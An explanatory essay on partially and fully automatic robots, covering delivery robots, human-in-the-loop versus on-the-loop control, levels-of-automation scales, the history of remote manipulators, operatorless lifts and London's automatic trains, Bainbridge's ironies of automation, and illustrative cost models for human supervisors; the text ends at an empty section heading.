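# Partially and fully automatic robots: keeping a human in control as an answer to fear of unsupervised machines

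## What partial and full automation mean

A partially automatic robot, which engineers usually call semi-autonomous, does part of a task by itself and relies on a person to do the rest, or to give permission, supervise or step in when it gets into trouble. A fully automatic (fully autonomous) robot completes its task and recovers from problems without anyone steering, approving or watching. Surgical robots, most military drones and most delivery robots are partially automatic, and some could do more alone than their makers, owners or governments allow.

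One explanation for this restraint is that people fear a machine nobody supervises, so designers put a person in charge of it. There are also practical explanations. The technology still fails in some situations, automating the last few percent of the work can cost more than paying an operator, and somebody has to be liable after an accident. A delivery robot with human oversight may also get a permit more easily in some cities, according to the trade magazine R&D World. Telling these reasons apart requires more precise terms, because the everyday words ("autonomous", "control", even "fear") each have several meanings.

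### One robot at a crossing

Take a delivery robot, a wheeled cool box that carries meals along the pavement, as it reaches a kerb with traffic going by.

In teleoperation, a worker in a distant office drives a delivery robot across a road using its cameras and a joystick. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) describes a self-driving model that Coco Robotics, an American company, launched after relying on remote drivers. Alternatively, the robot stops at the kerb, finds a gap in the traffic, sends the office a request and waits for the worker to approve before crossing. Or it crosses on its own while the worker watches the video, ready to stop it. If the worker sees trouble and takes the controls, this is called a takeover.

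The robot may also cross the road with nobody watching. If a wheel jams, it has to free itself or reach a safe stop, a state in which it can wait without harming anyone, such as at the kerb rather than in the middle of the road.

Companies mix these arrangements within a single trip. Ali Kashani, chief executive of Serve Robotics, told TechCrunch that in some Los Angeles neighbourhoods the remote video feed switched off and the robot went on without a human. The video came back on at intersections, and the robot could request help when it met something unexpected. Such help is usually called remote assistance if the worker only answers a question or suggests a path while the robot controls its own movements.

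Baemin's delivery robots in Seoul cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). They travel more than 7,000 kilometres a month, so if that share holds for a typical month, people still intervene over about 56 kilometres. One operator now supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start, according to *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026). By the strict definition, these robots are still partially automatic, even though the operator rarely intervenes, because they depend partly on the operator to get out of trouble.

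### In the loop and on the loop

The robot that waits for a worker's approval has a *human in the loop*, while the robot that crosses as a worker watches has a *human on the loop*. Nahavandi (2017), in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots*, defines an in-the-loop machine as one that works for a time, then halts until a person commands it to continue. An on-the-loop machine carries out the whole task while a person monitors it and can interfere. His in-the-loop example is the Patriot antimissile system, which, as he describes it, can select a target by rules that people have set but holds fire until an operator confirms. His on-the-loop example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships. Once the crew has switched it on, it searches for, tracks and engages targets by itself, but the supervisor has an abort button.

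A human oversees both partially and fully automatic robots, but the two differ in what happens when that person does nothing. If the operator is distracted, the Patriot in this description does not fire, while the Phalanx does. If the worker supervising a delivery robot looks away, a robot that needs approval stays on the kerb, while one that is only being watched keeps rolling. A person on the loop therefore protects the public only while paying attention, and only if there is time to act.

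### What "autonomous" covers

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, define robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and pursue objectives without direct outside guidance, especially from human operators. They distinguish it from automation, the broader term for reducing human involvement in a task by any means. A factory welding robot is automated and can run for weeks with almost no human involvement, but it has very little autonomy in this sense because its engineers have arranged the workspace so that almost nothing unexpected happens. A delivery robot needs more autonomy because it meets dogs and roadworks that nobody listed in advance. It has to turn sensor readings into a picture of the street, choose what to do, move, and look again.

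*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two senses of the word, *self-sufficiency* (getting by without outside help) and *self-directedness* (freedom from outside control). A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient in a room. A robot that can perform every step of a job but begins none of them without an order is entirely self-sufficient and not self-directed at all. Fear of unsupervised machines seems to be a fear of self-directedness. People irritated by a robot stuck across the pavement are complaining about its lack of self-sufficiency, which an engineer can fix without giving the robot more freedom.

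The label also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Some of the cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles, could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous at city driving but, as Johnson and colleagues point out, fully autonomous at following an empty road. Almost any machine can be called fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Jones's report describes Coco's new model as "fully autonomous" and also mentions human workers who help the company track congestion.

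### The ladders

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation at a time when they thought a fully autonomous undersea robot out of reach. Popular opinion then held that a system was either automated or it wasn't, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, presents the levels as a reply to that notion. Six of the ten, in the condensed wording that most later writers use, come out like this for the robot at the kerb:

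| Level | Who does what | At the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person takes every decision and action | A worker drives the robot across |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The screen marks a gap in the traffic, and the worker drives |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The robot crosses after a click |
| 6 | The person has a limited time to veto | The robot crosses in five seconds unless the worker stops it |
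| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The robot crosses and reports it afterwards |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the person | The robot crosses, whatever the worker wants |

The human leaves the loop between levels 5 and 6. If the human doesn't respond, the machine waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. The wording of level 10 doesn't distinguish a machine that nobody happens to be watching from one that nobody can overrule, and much of the argument about "full autonomy" also confuses the two.

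Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers adapted the idea to robots in 2014. They split a task into sensing, planning and acting, and recorded whether the person, the robot or both do each part. In ordinary teleoperation, the person does the planning, while the person and robot share the sensing and acting. In "batch processing", the person still plans, but the robot carries out the plan alone. Under full autonomy, the robot does all three. This breakdown is more informative than a single number because it shows which parts of the task the person still does.

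The Society of Automotive Engineers has a separate scale for cars, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4 nobody has to take over the driving as long as certain conditions hold, such as a particular district or fair weather. Serve used the same terms for its pavement robots. Kashani claimed that Level 4 robots need no human in the loop *to ensure safety*, which still allows for a human to rescue them when they get stuck.

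### Where a single ladder misleads

According to its title, Sheridan and Verplank's table covered decision making for "a single elemental decisive step". Johnson and colleagues complain that later researchers applied it to whole systems and whole jobs. No single number from the table can describe a delivery trip in which the robot swerves round a bin without telling anyone, waits for approval at a road, and needs a worker to drive it out of a hole, all within ten minutes.

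The order of the levels is doubtful too. At level 3, the computer narrows the options down to a few and the person chooses. Although this sounds like firm human control, Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power if the person has no other way of learning what the options were.

In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) challenge the underlying assumption that a person and a robot divide a fixed amount of control, so that 90 percent human involvement leaves 10 percent for the robot. Of the 500 research papers they reviewed, only 235 defined robot autonomy or implied a definition, and 178 of those took it to mean the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. Another 238 used the word only as a label.

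They replace the single scale with separate measures of how little the operator is involved and how far the robot itself works towards a goal. A teleoperated robot has a busy operator and contributes little itself. A robot that wanders at random has no operator and no goal, so it scores high on the first measure and zero on the second. A drone swarm typically combines high robot involvement with high human involvement, which a single scale cannot represent. Shneiderman (2020) makes the same observation and urges designers to seek high automation and high human control together.

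People can also exert control before the robot moves. Kim and colleagues contrast a robot that receives exact instructions (forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre) with one that receives only a destination. Nobody needs to be present while either robot runs, but the programmer has already decided nearly everything the first robot will do. A company that decides in which neighbourhoods the video may go off is also exercising control in advance, which passers-by don't see.

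Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy led to more trust in the robot and another in which it led to less. Their explanation is that the first study seems to have varied how often a human intervened, while the second seems to have varied how capable the robot's mind appeared. This is an interpretation of two studies, not a test, but it gives reason to be wary of any finding that people "fear autonomous robots" if it does not specify what the robot did and who was supervising it.

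### What people might be afraid of

"Fear of robots" also covers several different fears. The most obvious is fear of physical harm. Rojas describes a widely viewed video in which a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. The company replied that nobody had been driving the robot remotely, and that a system meant to yield to pedestrians had put it in his way. People can also fear losing control of a machine that has never hurt anyone, because they worry that nobody could stop it if it did. Others fear for their jobs, and some people feel uneasy when a machine judges and decides, because they had thought of these as distinctively human abilities.

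Different fears of robots are hard to tell apart by observing people's behavior. Kim and colleagues note that people may hesitate to deal with a robot because they have less control over it or because its intelligence threatens them. A human supervisor addresses some of these fears much better than others. A stop button can ease fears of harm and loss of control, but not a courier's fear of being replaced when an employer hires one operator to supervise twenty robots.

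Fiction has usually presented the fears together. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, a factory sells artificial workers. They take over the world's work, people become idle, and the robots then revolt and kill all but one human. Isaac Asimov later coined the name "Frankenstein complex" for the public's fear of robots, after the scientist in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel who creates a living being, recoils from it and abandons it. In Asimov's stories, ordinary people expect robots to replace or dominate them, although every robot has a built-in law against harming humans. The manufacturers try to reassure the public, sometimes by hiding the truth, but have little success.

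Asimov's robots are designed to be safe without supervision, but the public in his stories fears them anyway. This is a novelist's guess about how people would react, and it doesn't separate fear of unsupervised robots from other fears. In some of the stories, people most fear the robots that look most human, which would be a fear of resemblance.

### Three claims

The case for human control as an answer to fear needs three separate claims to hold.

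The first claim is that people fear unsupervised operation itself, apart from any fear of robots that are heavy, look human or could take their jobs. Evidence for this would have to show that people react worse to the same robot doing the same thing once they learn that nobody is supervising it.

The second is that human control reduces the fear, but this depends on who has the control. A pedestrian beside the delivery robot usually cannot stop it, and may not know that the worker in the office can. People may be calmed by perceived control, the belief that they themselves can affect what the robot does, and even a button connected to nothing could give them that belief.

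The third is that human control makes the machine safer. Two delivery robots crashed at bus shelters within two days of each other one March, and the companies' explanations, reported in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, give conflicting evidence on this. Serve blamed three sensors that failed at once, while Coco blamed poor light and the judgement of a remote operator, who had decided to steer round a post by going through the shelter.

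## Why early designers kept an operator

Engineers were deciding how much to leave to a machine long before anyone built a delivery robot, and many of them explained their choices in papers, patents and statements to officials. These records are good evidence of why designers kept an operator, because if they did so mainly to calm the public, some of them should have said so. A lack of such statements should still be interpreted with care, since engineers writing for other engineers had little reason to discuss public fear. The records are poor evidence of whether keeping an operator had the intended effect. An inventor can describe a device meant to reassure riders without knowing whether it does, and a minister can defend the man in the cab without knowing how many accidents he prevents.

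### Hot cells and the seabed

The modern remote-controlled arm was developed to protect its operator from danger. Around 1945 Raymond Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, developed "master-slave" manipulators for handling radioactive material. The operator stood outside a sealed "hot cell" and moved a master arm, and a slave arm inside the cell copied the movement through mechanical linkages. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes how electric and hydraulic drives later replaced the tapes and cables in these linkages, and how closed-circuit television let the operator sit any distance away. Sheridan also describes how the Navy attached such arms to submarines, and how offshore oil and cable-laying firms used them in place of divers.

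Early designers kept a human operator because the human was the control system. Nobody in this history did so as a concession to anyone. Goertz moved the operator's body out of harm's way but still relied on the operator's eyes, hands and judgement. Automation came later, partly to deal with the delays caused by distance. When the picture from a remote arm arrives late, as it does from the moon, the operator has to make a small movement, wait to see the result, then make another. A computer at the far end can react to a contact at once. Supervisory control worked around the delay by having a person set the goals and a computer carry out the movements for limited periods.

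Some people inside and outside NASA would like to automate everything, Sheridan wrote, but they can't. Many tasks are too unpredictable for a preprogrammed machine. Others come up only once, so a special device for each would cost too much and weigh too much.

His group at MIT had given a longer list of reasons in the late 1970s, in the same undersea research that produced the ten-level scale. Human divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, or going past them at serious risk, and the group found the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea alarming. Remote-controlled arms could go deeper, but they were clumsy, their cameras worked poorly in cloudy water, and their signals were delayed and noisy. Some underwater jobs were the same every time and suited fixed automation, but many varied. Completely autonomous robots were not yet feasible. Undersea equipment, like aerospace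 equipment, also needed conservative design because failures cost so much.

The group therefore concluded that the quickest and most reliable approach was to add a modest amount of computing to a remote-controlled arm and keep the operator, at least for planning and decisions. They expected computers to take over some human functions in time, and the remaining ones to become more demanding.

Public fear is not on the list, though there is no public on the seabed and the buyers were navies and oil companies. The undersea case shows that technical limits and cost are enough to produce a partially automatic robot, even without public fear. We can't tell from it what happens when the machine shares a pavement or a lift shaft with ordinary people.

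### SUPERMAN

The group built its compromise into SUPERMAN, a system T. L. Brooks developed for his thesis. The arm was a modified master-slave manipulator of an Argonne design, with a computer between the master and the slave. An operator could still control the slave arm by hand, either with switches and a joystick that set the speed of each movement or with a master arm that the slave copied.

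The group distinguished two ways for a person and a computer to divide the work. They can *share* control by working on the same task at the same time, for example when the computer handles a tedious part of a movement while the person steers the rest. They can also *trade* control, with the computer taking complete control for a while as the person watches. SUPERMAN's stored programs worked by trading. The operator built a string of commands on a panel of dedicated buttons, pressed another button to run it, and monitored the result.

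The operator could regain control in two ways. Pressing the stop button froze the arm until the operator either let the program continue or returned to manual control. Pulling on the control stick gave the operator command immediately. But while the computer was moving the slave arm, the master arm no longer matched its position, so an abrupt correction at takeover could swing the slave arm into something. Brooks addressed this problem, which recurs throughout the history of partial automation, by adding a separate takeover state in which the system removed the mismatch before the operator continued.

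One of the stored programs took a nut off a bolt:

1. The operator places the gripper on the nut, and the computer records the position.
2. The gripper closes with a set force and turns through 180 degrees.
3. The arm pulls a short distance away from the bolt.
4. If the arm meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on the thread. The arm moves back, opens its jaws, returns to the recorded position and repeats the turn.
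5. If the resistance is lower, the nut has come free and the program ends.

Another command made all positions relative to the gripper's starting position, so the same program would work on a nut somewhere else. The person chose the nut, and the computer determined how many turns the nut needed by sensing resistance.

Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, timed supervisory control against four kinds of manual control. The six tasks were fetching a tool, putting it back, removing a nut, sorting thirteen samples into two buckets, working a valve, and digging. Seven people took part across 680 runs. Supervisory control was faster than three of the manual methods and slightly slower than the fourth, a master arm that fed forces back to the operator's hand. Error rates were lower under supervisory control throughout, and untrained people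 gained more from it than trained ones. The largest savings came in fetching and returning the tool, where the rack never moved and the operator only had to press a button.

The study was small. Three people did most of the tasks, only one did the valve and digging tasks, and the most experienced subject was Brooks himself. The experimenters also noticed by accident that subjects complained of fatigue and boredom and needed rests during the manual runs, but did the supervised trials back to back without complaint. Subjects sometimes pressed the wrong button, though, and the computer then delivered the sample to the wrong bucket.

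In these trials, Brooks and Sheridan compared a person helped by a computer with a person working alone, and their results support adding the computer. They had no fully automatic arm to include in the comparison, so the trials didn't test whether keeping the human was better and shouldn't be used, as they sometimes are, to argue for human control in general.

### Lifts

The best-known story about fear of automation is about the lift. Henn told it on American public radio, in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, as a lesson for self-driving cars. Lifts that needed no attendant existed by 1900, but people hated them. They walked in, saw nobody at the controls and walked out to look for the operator. In 1945 New York's lift operators went on strike, which kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs and cost a hundred million dollars in lost taxes. Building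 owners demanded a change, so the industry tried to win riders over. Its advertisements showed children pressing the buttons and a grandmother riding in the car. A recorded voice asked passengers to choose a floor, a big red button let them stop the lift, and a telephone connected them to help.

Henn's source for much of this is Lee Gray, a historian of the lift. Gray has also written a far more detailed account based on patents and trade journals, and the popular story matches it rather poorly.

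Gray traces the push button to 1886 in Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. That year, the Boston engineer John Clark applied for a patent on a hydraulic lift that moved while someone held a button down. In 1891 Andrew Coyle applied for a patent on a lift with a button for each floor, a call button on each landing, and a switch under the car's floor that disabled the landing buttons while anyone was inside. Cyprien Mailloux, whose patents date from 1895, designed for private houses and "unskilled persons". His car's panel had three buttons, marked up, down and stop.

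The stop button predates the nervous riders it supposedly calmed, and on Mailloux's panel it was an ordinary part of driving the lift. Elevator World's *Elevator Car Equipment in the Early 20th Century* describes a supplier's catalogue that offered telephones for cars with attendants, to keep them in touch with the dispatcher and for use in accidents and repairs. Manufacturers may well have used both devices later to soothe people, but they did not invent them for that. The recorded voice is more likely to have been invented to calm riders, but it had other uses too. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* reports that in a 1953 patent application, the engineer Charles Lerch proposed using a recording to tell people on the landing to stand back while others got out.

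Busy buildings seem to have kept attendants mostly because of the crowds. The early push-button lifts answered one call at a time, and they stopped level with the floor only if they ran fairly slowly. These faults mattered little in a private house but made the lifts hopeless in an office tower at nine in the morning. Engineers solved the levelling problem only in the early 1920s.

In 1925 a team at Otis, the lift manufacturer, applied for patents on three versions of an automatic lift within four months. According to Elevator World, the February version stopped by itself at the right floors but still had an operator, who pressed the buttons for passengers, worked the doors and started the car. The operator could also skip floors when the car was full, run it at half speed to space out the traffic, and keep the lift going in a fire if the doors failed. A version for department stores stopped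 at every floor while the operator announced the merchandise. The third had no operator, and its panel had only floor buttons, a safety switch and a direction switch.

The same engineers could therefore design the lift with or without an attendant in the same spring. Gray reads the crowded panel of the February design as a sign of reluctance to remove the operator altogether, particularly from large buildings with fast lifts. Worry about riders' feelings may have contributed, but the switches were for handling traffic and breakdowns.

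Another arrangement, "dual control", is even harder to explain by fear. Gray describes it as a stopgap for busy buildings, in which an operator ran the lift during the morning, noon and evening rushes and passengers ran it themselves with push buttons for the rest of the day. If riders could not bear an unattended car, owners would have most needed an attendant in the quiet hours, when somebody might have to ride alone, but owners who chose this system paid for one when the lifts were full.

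The cost of operators and complaints about them were both reasons to remove them. An Otis engineer estimated in 1927 that two lifts running day and night needed four operators, at about $4,000 a year. A trade article of 1926 praised the automatic lift because it never loafed in the hallways and never forgot to stop. Otis advertised push-button control that year as "Safer and surer than human hands and heads". The advertisement ran in an architects' magazine, so Otis aimed it at people who bought lifts, and it doesn't show what passengers thought.

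In 1950 Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, still considered lifts without operators "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic, but he disliked the space an attendant took up. For these reasons, he patented a system that put a television camera and a two-way speaker in each car and moved the operators to a console, preferably on the ground floor. They would ask passengers for their destination and press the button for them. Delivery-robot companies now use a similar arrangement.

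This evidence doesn't prove that riders were calm, and some probably were worried, since manufacturers put a grandmother in their advertisements. But the recorded worry dates from when the industry was removing attendants, and the industry responded by giving riders a button and a voice rather than a supervisor in the car. Henn notes that New York now has almost no lift operators and concludes that these innovations worked. The strike, the wage bill, better controls and habit could also have contributed to the operators' disappearance, and advertisements and patents aren't enough to separate their effects.

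### Trains

London had a fully automatic underground railway from 1927. According to London Reconnections' *Automatic for the People*, the Post Office Railway ran mail trains with nobody aboard over six and a half miles of double track. The Victoria line, which opened in 1968 with automatically driven passenger trains, had an operator in every cab. Passengers, unlike mail, can be frightened and may need rescuing, so the contrast between the two railways can't be taken as a measure of public fear alone.

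London's Underground proposed an unstaffed passenger shuttle on the Aldwych branch, a short stretch of tunnel off the Piccadilly line. The Ministry of Transport refused in May 1935, mainly because no staff would be there to deal with a serious problem such as "the occurrence of … smoke". Drivers at the time reached the controller by clipping a telephone to wires along the tunnel wall, and passengers on their own would probably have had no means of calling for help. The objection was about evacuation, since a train could easily stop by itself but its passengers would not be safe in a smoky tunnel.

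Planners openly returned to the idea of full automation in the 1960s. NZPA-Reuter's *Automation In New Tube* (1962) reported that London's new line might have driverless trains. Around the same time, the London Transport Board hoped to fully automate an extension of the Aldwych branch to Waterloo, partly to improve the financial case for it. The government would allow either that extension or an extension of the Victoria line to Brixton, but not both.

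London Transport first tried automatic driving on one District line train, which ran in passenger service from April 1963. Hansard (1963), the record of Parliament, reports that the Chief Inspecting Officer of Railways tested the equipment and was satisfied that it did not endanger the public. A larger trial began between Hainault and Woodford in April 1964. When a member of parliament asked about these "driverless trains", the transport minister, Ernest Marples, objected to the word. He replied that each train had an operator at the front to keep a lookout, work the doors and take over if required (Hansard, 1964). Marples did not mention reassurance, but he may have corrected the word partly to reassure people.

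The engineers gave similar reasons but said more about money. Railway Signaling & Communications' *Automatic Train Operation* (1965) printed abstracts of papers from a London conference held the previous autumn. R. Dell and A. W. Manser, London Transport's chief signal and mechanical engineers, listed the advantages of automatic driving as a more regular service, more trains per hour, lower energy use, enforced speed limits, quicker recovery from delays and possibly fewer staff. They planned for one attendant on each train.

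Their counterparts in Stockholm, O. Kekonius and N. O. Kallberg, were more specific about the operator's job. Their automatic pilot could not drive under the most restrictive signal, which limited trains to 9 miles per hour, so the driver had to take over. The operator also had to set gentler braking on the one or two days a year when a particular kind of snow made the rails slippery, and to watch for obstacles on the track. They admitted that watching for obstacles had no final solution yet, because an operator with almost nothing to do between stations might need some device to keep him alert. Drivers on the Victoria line developed a habit that partly helps with this. They keep a hand on the controller while the train drives itself, as a 1999 photograph in *1967 tube stock* shows, so that they can apply the emergency brake without delay.

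Labour influenced the design more through the wish to save staff than through a demand to keep drivers. An Underground train normally needed a driver at the front and a guard at the rear. Kekonius and Kallberg wanted the automatic pilot to make it easy to go from two crew members to one, and compared it to the power steering that had made one-man buses possible. London's automatic trains also carried one person, who worked the doors and then pressed two buttons to start, so the Victoria line needed one fewer crew member per train. Smith (1966), in *Victoria Line Signalling Principles*, wrote that London Transport wanted "as many automatic features as possible" so that the line would need the fewest staff. Thomas, in *London's New Victoria Line*, gave newspaper readers the same reason in August 1968.

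According to Smith's paper, the line's protection against collisions depended little on the operator's attention. The rails carried a coded signal, and if a train lost the code or went too fast for it, the emergency brake came on automatically. The operator mattered when the automatic equipment failed, because he could then drive on at up to 22 miles per hour with a code and 10 without one. The ministry had found that the Aldwych plan lacked this means of rescue. The line was therefore partially automatic by any definition that includes recovery from trouble, although a government spokesman promised in Hansard (1968) that it "will be fully automatic".

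The automatic system also needed an operator on ordinary days. Smith hoped that trains would stop within five feet of the mark, but according to London Reconnections, operators quite often had to intervene to prevent a train from overrunning it, and the fault persisted for most of the life of the original trains. London Transport ran a train without any crew on part of the Central line in January 1980, but it carried no fare-paying passengers either.

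Later writers often say that the operator was there to comfort people. RailScot (2020) reproduces a line from *The Scotsman* about a driver "sitting upfront for reassurance". An anonymous contributor to the online discussion *Victoria Line* recalls that driverless trains seemed "a step too far" because they would have upset passengers and caused trouble with the staff. Both may be right, since people tend to discuss such motives in meetings and leave them out of engineering papers. But neither writer offers a document from the 1960s, while Marples, the engineers and the ministry of 1935 cited doors, obstacles, breakdowns and smoke, which would have justified keeping someone on the train even if no passenger had been nervous.

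Putting an operator aboard also created a danger that the mail railway did not have. In the Victoria line's early days, a driver pressed the start buttons and nothing happened, apparently because a set of doors had not closed. He stepped onto the platform to see to them, and the train left without him. Engineers hurriedly modified the circuits. In October 1990, according to Londonist's *A brief history of the Victoria line*, another driver stopped at a red signal near Seven Sisters and climbed down to use a trackside telephone, but forgot to switch the controls from automatic to manual. The signal turned green and the train set off towards him. He squeezed into a niche just in time, then narrowly avoided the train following it.

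## Models of when a human supervisor helps

Engineers in Stockholm worried that a train operator might lose concentration between stations, but they treated this as a minor unresolved problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made it part of an argument about any machine that relies on a person to take over when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial process plants, where an automatic controller keeps the process steady and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. She concluded that better automation may make the operator more important but less able to help.

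Other researchers have written formulas for parts of the problem. These can show how good a supervisor would have to be to make a machine safer or cheaper to run, but not how well people actually supervise machines.

### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and so try to automate them out of the system. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary set of tasks, and designers often give little thought to supporting the person who does them. An operator supervising delivery robots, for example, would deal with blocked pavements and jammed wheels but not the easy crossings.

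Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An expert who has only been watching may have become a novice again. When an operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so he should be more skilled and less busy than average.

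Knowledge also fades without frequent use, and people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have that experience.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing. In manually controlled plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a machine within seconds must make decisions with very little information.

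Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to force them to look at the display, but operators can copy down the numbers without taking them in.

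The last step in the argument is that no person can check each decision as a computer makes it, because the computer can decide faster, weigh more factors and apply its criteria more exactly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and has no good basis for that either if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring an impossible task. The problem is smaller for a worker watching a delivery robot at a kerb, who can see the same traffic as the robot and usually has time to think, than for the supervisor of a Phalanx gun, who has far less time.

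Bainbridge still expected people to remain in automated systems, because efficiency is not the only criterion. Automating some modes of operation would cost more than the product justified, and in other cases "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". The earlier papers on undersea arms and automatic trains make no such claim about the public, and Bainbridge gave it half a sentence and no evidence. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the rest of her paper, because if both are right, the public insists on having a person who often cannot do the job it expects of them.

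Her remedies depend on how fast a process fails and how cheaply it can stop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the operator has several minutes, he can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Failures that take only seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. Shutdown is harder to apply to an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight. A delivery robot can stop safely on the pavement, but not halfway across a road.

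Bainbridge recommends alarms to help operators notice trouble, and alarms on the alarms if necessary. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the process is beyond control. If a person has to monitor the computer's individual decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace the person can follow, even if another method is more efficient. Operators could keep their skills by controlling the plant by hand briefly each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often to keep the operator alert, since the operator would stop trusting it.

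The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because an operator who intervenes only twice a year doesn't get the practice on the job that one who handles alarms all day does.

### What a supervisor costs and saves

Whether a supervisor justifies that investment can partly be calculated. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a way to decide whether a person or an automatic device should detect failures. The method compares the two using how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and how likely a failure is. Similar quantities give a simple test for whether to add a supervisor to a robot that can already work alone. The values in this table are invented for illustration.

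| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the robot makes a serious error in a task | Varies |
| d | Share of those errors that the supervisor catches in time | 0.8 |
| C | Cost of an error that nobody catches | $100,000 |
| f | Share of trouble-free tasks in which the supervisor intervenes needlessly | 0.01 |
| k | Cost of a needless intervention | $20 |
| s | Cost of supervising one task | $5 |

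Without a supervisor, errors cost an average of p × C per task. With one, they cost p × (1 − d) × C, but the owner also pays (1 − p) × f × k for needless interventions and s for the supervisor's time. The supervisor therefore pays when:

p × d × C > (1 − p) × f × k + s

With the invented values, the right side is about $5.20 and the left side is $80,000 × p, so the two are equal when the robot makes about one serious error in 15,400 tasks. The supervisor costs less than the accidents he prevents only if the robot makes serious errors more often than that.

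Nearly all of the $5.20 pays for the supervisor's time. If one worker could watch ten robots equally well, s would fall to 50 cents and the break-even point would move to about one error in 114,000 tasks. Needless interventions matter little here because they cost only $20 each, perhaps the price of a late meal. But an intervention can also cause an accident. Coco said this happened when its remote operator steered a robot through a bus shelter. If k averaged $1,000, the break-even point would be about one error in 5,300 tasks.

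The weak point of the calculation is d, which the formula treats as fixed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the job into monitoring and intervention, and describes monitoring as a search for signs of trouble. A supervisor therefore has to notice an error and be able to stop it. For a supervisor who notices 90 percent of errors but can act in time on only half of those, d is 0.45. The framework lists poor attention, motivation and training as possible reasons for missing the signs.

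If Bainbridge is right, d, the share of errors the supervisor catches, should also fall as errors grow rarer, because he gets less practice and has less to keep him alert. Suppose, again as an illustration, that he catches 80 percent of errors when the robot errs once in 1,000 tasks, and that this share halves each time errors become ten times rarer. Supervision still costs about $5.20 per task.

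| Robot's error rate | Saving per task if d stays at 0.8 | d if it falls | Saving per task if d falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $80.00 | 0.80 | $80.00 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $16.00 | 0.49 | $9.86 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8.00 | 0.40 | $4.00 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $4.00 | 0.32 | $1.62 |

The break-even point is now about one error in 8,200 tasks instead of one in 15,400. An owner who measured d only on an early, clumsy robot could keep paying for a supervisor who is no longer worth the cost.

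When a robot rarely makes errors, most of its supervisor's interventions would be mistakes. If the robot makes one error in 10,000 tasks, a supervisor who intervenes needlessly one percent of the time does so about 100 times and can intervene usefully at most once.

A supervisor who loses the owner money can still prevent accidents. In the last row of the table, he prevents about a third of them, and whether that is worth $5.20 a task depends on C. A company that counts only its own repair bills will choose a lower C than a pedestrian would. Public fear can also affect the calculation. If a city would withdraw a company's permit after an unsupervised accident but not after a supervised one, having a supervisor reduces the cost of an accident even if he fails to prevent it. The company would then have a financial reason to keep a supervisor who adds no safety.

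Owners can also choose to supervise only some decisions. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a cost formula for AI agents that decide some steps alone and pass others to a person. Passing on a step costs extra, and each error the machine makes alone carries a penalty, so the machine should ask for help when the penalty multiplied by its chance of error exceeds the extra cost. If an error costs $1,000 and asking costs $2, it should ask when it has more than one chance in 500 of being wrong. Serve's practice of turning the video back on at intersections follows roughly this logic. But the formula has no penalty for human errors, which amounts to assuming that the person never makes any. Using it also requires a good estimate of when the machine is likely to be wrong.

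### One person and many robots

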